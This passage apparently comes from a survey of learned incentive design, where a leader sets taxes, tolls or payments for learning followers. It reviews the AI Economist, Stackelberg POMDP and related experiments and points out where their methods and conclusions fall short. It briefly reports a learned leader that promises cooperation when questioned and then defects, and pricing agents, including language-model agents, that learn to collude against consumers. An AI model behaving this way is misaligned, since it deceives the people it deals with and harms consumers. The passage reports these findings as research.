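The basic version assumes that the followers respond exactly to the charges, and that the only noise is in the record of the charges used for estimation. In a second version, noise also affects the followers' costs. This noise would bias ordinary least squares, so the leader issues each probing charge three times. It combines the first two responses so that their independent errors cancel on average, and uses the third to check that the followers are far enough from their limits. The rates stay the same when measured against a leader that knows the preferences but faces the same noise. This version requires bounded noise and a wide enough range of actions.

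Both versions assume that in every round the followers play the Nash equilibrium for the current charges, which is unique under the convexity condition. The method therefore allows the leader to be learning, but not the followers. In the well example, a charge of 0.5 eventually reduces pumping from 1.2 units to 1, but a leader that observes the firms halfway through this adjustment sees a drop only to 1.1. If it extrapolates linearly from that drop to reach its target of 1 unit, it sets a charge of 1, twice the correct one, and the firms eventually pump only 0.8 units.

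## Simulation experiments with learned incentives

Observing the followers too early is a bigger problem when they are neural networks. They may take thousands of episodes to adapt to a new tax, and nothing in their training shows for certain that they have finished adapting. Some researchers retrain the followers for every candidate incentive, some train the leader and followers at the same time, and some prepare the followers in advance. Most of these methods have no convergence proof, so how useful their results are to a designer depends largely on how the followers responded.

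### Retraining the followers for every incentive

In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) train the followers until their learning converges and record the designer's payoff before trying another incentive. Because each trial takes a lot of computation, they choose the next incentive by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the payoffs so far and picks the incentive with the highest expected improvement. The method needs no gradients, but the designer has to know the followers' rewards, or a good proxy, to simulate them.

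The method is for Markov potential games. These games have a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Self-interested agents therefore all optimize the same function, which makes their learning much more likely to converge.

Mguni and colleagues ran one test on a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads representing part of London. The designer's goal was to spread traffic evenly. Within 150 trials, it found three roads to toll, and the drivers' total costs fell substantially. In another test, 2,000 agents chose where to locate, much as taxi drivers do, and the designer's goal was to make their locations match a target distribution. Over 200 trials, the learned rewards brought the agents almost exactly to the target. Mguni and colleagues treat convergence as evidence of equilibrium and don't measure how much an agent could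 still gain by changing its strategy.

The theory behind the method has two gaps. The paper states that adding incentives to a potential game always produces another potential game. But suppose two agents have no rewards of their own, and the designer pays each agent 1 for winning at rock-paper-scissors and charges it 1 for losing. The result has no equilibrium in pure strategies, while every finite potential game has one. (Payments that depend only on an agent's own action avoid this problem, at least in one-shot games.)

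The paper also states that the equilibria change continuously with the incentive, but the proof only bounds how fast the agents' returns change, so their behaviour can still jump. For example, the two-by-two game is a potential game, as all games with a single follower are, and its follower switches abruptly at a payment of 0.7. With thousands of agents, such jumps may average out, which could be why the search worked well in these tests.

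### Training the designer and the followers together

Retraining the followers after each change in incentives is too slow when each follower needs millions of steps. *The AI Economist* (2020) instead trains a tax planner and the taxpayers at the same time. The taxpayers are workers in a small simulated world who gather resources, trade them and build houses for income. Their incomes differ because their skills do. The planner sets tax rates either to balance equality and productivity or to achieve high total welfare with more weight on poorer workers.

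The planner and the workers both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. Training is unstable because each side's learning changes the other's environment. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) stabilise it with a curriculum in *The AI Economist*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the workers first adapt to random taxes, and the planner starts learning only afterwards.

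The main baseline is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to how strongly incomes respond to them. In a one-step economy, where this formula gives the known optimum, the learned taxes matched it within statistical noise. In a four-worker version of the building game, the survey reports that the learned taxes beat the Saez baseline by 8% on weighted welfare and 12% on equality times productivity. The survey adds that this ranking depends on the measure of welfare and on which responses the simulation allows. For example, the simulated workers can't emigrate.

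The one-step result is good evidence that the method can find an optimal tax. Nobody knows the optimum in the building game, so that experiment can only show that the learned taxes did better than the baselines. The workers don't train to convergence under each tax, so the planner may miss the Stackelberg equilibrium. According to Gerstgrasser and Parkes, the planner also seems to collect reward while the workers are still adapting.

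A planner that scores taxes before workers adapt can choose one that lowers its score once they do. Suppose one worker earns 9 and another earns 1, and the planner's score is total income times an equality index that runs from 0 to 1. The index is 0.2 here, so the score is 2. If the planner taxes all income and shares the revenue equally, the index rises to 1 and the score rises to 10. But the workers now keep only half of anything extra they earn. If they learn to work less until total income is 1, the score falls to 1, which is lower than with no tax.

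### Differentiating through the followers' updates

Yang and colleagues also update the designer and the agents at the same pace, but their designer looks one learning step ahead. Let θᵢ be the parameters of agent i's policy and η those of the incentive. After playing an episode, the agent takes a gradient step to

θ̂ᵢ = θᵢ + α gᵢ(θ, η),

where α is its learning rate. The gradient gᵢ depends on η because the agent's reward includes the incentive. The agents then play another episode with their new policies, and the designer uses the result to compute

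Σᵢ (∂θ̂ᵢ/∂η)ᵀ ∂J/∂θ̂ᵢ − ∇ψ(η).

Here J is the designer's return and ψ is the cost of the incentives. The first factor measures how the incentive changed what agent i learned, and the second measures how that change affected the designer's return. To compute the first factor, the designer needs the agents' parameters and gradients, or models of the agents fitted to their behaviour.

Looking only one step ahead can give the leader's incentive gradient the wrong sign. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader has committed to action 2 and pays the follower 0.7 for playing action 2. The follower plays each action half the time and has a learning rate of 1. A slightly higher payment moves the follower's parameter by a quarter of the increase, and its probability of playing 2 by a quarter of that. The leader earns 0.4 more when the follower plays 2, so the benefit term is 0.4/16 = 0.025. At a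 cost weight of 0.25, the cost term is 0.125. The leader therefore cuts the payment, although a slightly higher one would eventually make the follower always play 2. The two terms balance only at a learning rate of 5.

The method does well when the reward from cooperation far exceeds the penalty for it. In the Escape Room game, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls loses 1. With five agents, two of which must pull, the designer's best possible return is about 26, which is 30 for the three that leave, minus 2 for pulling and 2 for the incentives. Yang and colleagues' designer reached this optimum, as well as the optimum of about 40 with ten agents.

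A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the tuning runs. The designer's incentives had an effect only after the agents had learned from them, so an episode's return did not reflect the incentives given in that episode. The results were similar in Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste. The one-step-ahead designer rewarded one of two agents for cleaning while the other collected apples. With the ordinary designer, both agents mainly competed for the apples.

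#### A second look at the tax experiment

Yang and colleagues also rebuilt the core of the AI Economist and compared it with their own method and with US federal tax rates. Without a curriculum, their method gave the highest product of equality and productivity. It taxed the lowest bracket more than the US rates do and the next bracket less. Equality was lower than under the US rates, but trade and building increased enough that even less skilled workers earned more.

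The rebuilt AI Economist never did better than the US tax rates in the long run, though it did in the original experiments. The replication wasn't exact, because it used a smaller map and its workers first learned without taxes rather than under random ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that the planner's sudden introduction made training less stable, and they note that the extra settings are hard to tune. Each method was run only four times, which is too few to show which is better in general.

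Yang and colleagues' own results also show that a score can mislead if training stops before the workers have adapted to the tax. In one run with a curriculum, the product of equality and productivity reached an early peak around episode 1,300, when high taxes on skilled workers made incomes nearly equal. The workers then learned that high earnings no longer benefited them, and productivity fell to its lowest point by about episode 8,900. The designer later lowered the taxes on most high earners, and productivity recovered. Yang and colleagues don't test whether the workers were close to a best response at the end either.

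### Followers that respond at once

Gerstgrasser and Parkes avoid the delay by training a follower in advance to respond to any leader. In each training episode, the follower meets a different random leader and receives a short description of its policy, called a context, which lists the leader's actions in a fixed set of situations. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these situations could be the first round, a round after the other player cooperates, and a round after the other player defects. Once trained, the follower adapts to a new leader as soon as it has that leader's context.

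The experiments used 12 repeated games with two actions per player and ten rounds. In every game, the leader's final reward was at or near the known theoretical optimum, which is indirect evidence that the follower was responding well. Training took about 50,000 steps, including the follower's preparation. When the follower instead learned from scratch by Q-learning for every new leader, training took at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games the leader's reward was still far from the optimum after two million.

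When the follower responds instantly to the leader's policy, the leader may get no data about the value of its threats. Tit-for-tat works because the leader would punish a defection, but if the follower cooperates from the start, the leader never has a defection to punish. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that in some games neither Q-learning nor policy gradients can find the leader's best policy in this setting. They solve this by adding questions about the leader's policy to its episode before play begins, such as what it does after a defection. The learning algorithm then credits the leader's answers with the reward that follows.

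### The leader's problem as single-agent learning

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) extends this construction and earlier work by Brero and others. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Each episode has two phases. In the response phase, the followers' learning algorithm runs from scratch and queries the leader's policy for its actions in various situations, while the leader receives no reward. In the reward phase, the followers' policies stay fixed, and the leader plays the real game against them. The leader's policy may depend on the history of the game but not on the current phase.

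By the main theorem, an optimal policy of this kind is also the leader's best commitment, given how the followers learn. The theorem applies to the formulation and doesn't guarantee that PPO, which trains the leader in all three applications, will find the optimal policy. It also doesn't show that the followers best-respond, because it holds for any response algorithm of this type, including a bad one.

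Three small experiments show what goes wrong if the set-up is slightly different.

- **No credit for the response phase.** The leader plays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The follower samples one action from the leader and copies it. The leader then gets twice the follower's action minus its own, which averages p, so p = 1 is best. After 1,000 updates, p was 0.99 when the leader learned from both phases and 0.01 when it learned only from the reward phase. In the second case, playing 1 looked like a pure cost, as a payment does to a leader that follows only its direct gradient.
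- **A leader that knows the phase.** In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the leader earned 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for a valid commitment. It promised cooperation when questioned and then defected.
- **Reward while the follower learns.** In a version of the restaurant game, the leader can get 2 by insisting on its favourite outcome. It did so in all 25 runs when only the final game counted. When rewards from the follower's learning also counted, it did so in just 5 runs, because insisting was costly while the follower adapted slowly. If a failure to meet cost the leader 5, it gave in every time.

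A designer who cares about people's losses while they adjust should include them in the objective, as the last one does, but the solution may then differ from the Stackelberg commitment.

#### Selling with messages

The first application has the strongest check on the followers. A designer sells one item by making offers to two buyers in turn, and wants it to go to the buyer who values it more. In one example, the first buyer values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise at 1, and the second values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. With offers alone, the designer can achieve an average value of at most 0.38. If each buyer can first send one of two messages, the designer can reach 0.44, the highest possible.

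The buyers choose their messages by a no-regret algorithm, which runs until no buyer could gain more than 0.05 in normalised payoff by switching to one fixed message. Their joint behaviour is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. All 25 training runs reached 0.44.

In harder versions, each buyer had three to six possible values. At its best point in training, every run beat the best possible design without messages, but no final policy reached the full optimum with five or six values. With five values, a fifth of the runs reached the optimum at some point in training, so in that case the shortfall comes from the learning rather than the formulation.

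#### Sellers that learn to collude

In the second application, an online platform decides which of two sellers to display after seeing their prices. The sellers use Q-learning, which can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between them. They have the same unit cost, either 1.0 or 1.5, which the platform can't see. The platform's objective is to maximise consumer surplus, the value consumers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

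| Display rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Fixed price cap of 1.55 | 0.643 |
| Ceiling at the lower of the two prices, kept between 1.31 and 1.55 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.743 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% but did worse than the simple rule in the second row. Five of the 25 runs ended below even the fixed cap. The best learned rules reached 0.755. One of them agrees with the simple rule whenever the sellers' prices are equal and differs only in some cases where they aren't, which affects what the sellers experience while exploring. At low cost, this rule led the sellers to the same low price in all 25 tests, compared with 20 of 25 for the simple rule.

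Each response ends when neither seller's preferred actions have changed for 100,000 rounds, which does not guarantee that the sellers are best-responding. The best rules are therefore partly tuned to Q-learning, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold against other algorithms.

#### Trading ammunition in a video game

The third application uses followers that respond immediately. Two agents play separate games of *Space Invaders*, and one can sell the other scarce bullets, which are worth more to the buyer. The average price was 0.66 when the seller led and 0.24 when the buyer led.

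Before training the leaders, Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked that the followers reacted sensibly to prices. The buyer bought all five bullets at prices up to 0.5, fewer as the price rose, and none at 1. The researchers don't show that the buyer bought at the best times. The experiment shows that leading is valuable against these followers, but a better-trained buyer might have forced the seller to charge less, or been willing to pay more.

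### Taxing a large population

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models a government and many households, which form a mean-field population and share one policy. In each round of training, the households first move towards their best response to the current tax policy, and then the government updates that policy to promote economic growth. The table gives results for 100 households in the TaxAI simulator, which runs for at most 300 simulated years.

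| Policy | GDP per person | Social welfare | Income inequality (Gini) | Years the economy lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 33.0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Saez tax | 2.3 × 10¹² | 73.8 | 0.21 | 300 |
| US federal tax | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 94.2 | 0.40 | 290 |
| AI Economist | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 72.8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| AI Economist, pretrained on real data | 4.2 × 10¹² | 97.2 | 0.54 | 300 |
| Mean-field method | 9.6 × 10¹² | 96.9 | 0.52 | 300 |

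The mean-field method gave the highest GDP. With 100 households, the pretrained AI Economist achieved slightly higher social welfare, although Mi and colleagues say the mean-field method achieved the highest.

Most of the difference in GDP comes from whether the economy survived, which may depend more on the households' training than on the tax. When the number of households rose from 100 to 1,000, the economy under the US federal tax lasted one year instead of 290, and GDP per person was over three million times lower. Adding households shouldn't ruin an economy under the same tax. More likely, the households failed to learn how to act under it. If so, the baseline's low score is weak evidence about the tax.

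Mi and colleagues check the followers in their own method by reporting exploitability, which measures how far the policies are from a Nash equilibrium. It was 0.002 with 100 households and 0.023 with 1,000. Without the alternating updates, it rose to 3.2 and 1.2, and the government's payoff turned negative. These figures suggest that the households were responding well, provided the search for better household policies was thorough. They don't show that the government found its best commitment. The paper gives no such figures for the competing tax policies.

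In a further test, some households imitated real-world behaviour instead of using the learned policy. They ended up with less wealth and utility than the others, and GDP per person rose with the share of households that used the learned policy. Mi and colleagues present this result as a reason for households to adopt the policy. The result also means that the tax works less well when households behave more like real ones.

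### Do the predicted failures appear?

Ties appear where the theory predicts them. In Escape Room, the designer learned to pay slightly more than 1 to an agent whose cost was exactly 1. In the example with messages, one mechanism that achieves 0.44 leaves the first buyer indifferent between messages when its value is low. The designer can break this tie and still achieve 0.44 by charging 0.1 instead of nothing when the first buyer sends "high" and the second sends "low".

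Thresholds cause more trouble than exact ties. An incentive below 1 in Escape Room changes nothing, so an ordinary designer gets no signal to raise it, just as the leader's gradient is zero at low payments in the two-by-two game. Yang and colleagues' designer may have been helped by its payment function, which ranges from 0 to 2 with a midpoint of 1, so its payments probably started near the threshold.

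Cycles are harder to identify. The AI Economist's instability and the rise and fall of welfare in Yang and colleagues' run would be expected when the leader and followers keep reacting to each other, but neither is clearly a repeating cycle. Restarting the followers for each leader policy, as in the Stackelberg POMDP, removes this source of cycling. The sellers on the platform can still repeat a sequence of prices, in which case Gerstgrasser and colleagues average consumer surplus over the sequence.

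Training often ends at a poor solution. Five platform runs ended below the fixed cap, and in one of Yang and colleagues' four runs with a curriculum, welfare suddenly dropped around episode 150,000. As in the gridworld of Wei and colleagues, the same method gave very different results from different starts. This is a reason for designers to train many times and compare the results with simple rules. On the platform, a simple rule with only two numbers to tune beat the average neural network.

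*Deep mechanism design* notes that social dilemmas often have several equilibria, some in which everyone preserves a shared resource and others in which they exhaust it. A learned incentive may therefore score well because it favours an equilibrium that preserves the resource, or only because the simulated followers happened to find one.

### People, language models and deployed systems

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also tested a learned tax on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The tax achieved a trade-off between equality and productivity similar to that of the Saez tax, and higher welfare when poorer participants were given more weight. This is encouraging because the planner had trained only on simulated workers. However, the learned tax had a clearly better trade-off than the Saez tax in simulation, and this advantage did not carry over to people.

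The other experiments in this section used only simulated followers, as did the electricity-pricing test of He and colleagues and the building test of Kusaka and colleagues. None of these followers were language models, which could behave quite differently from Q-learning sellers or PPO workers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish and others in which pricing agents built on language models learned to collude at consumers' expense. A platform could test its display rule against such agents before using it.

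Stackelberg commitments are already used in security. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport and in wildlife protection. These systems choose where to send guards and don't pay or tax anyone, so they are evidence for the value of commitment but not for learned incentives.
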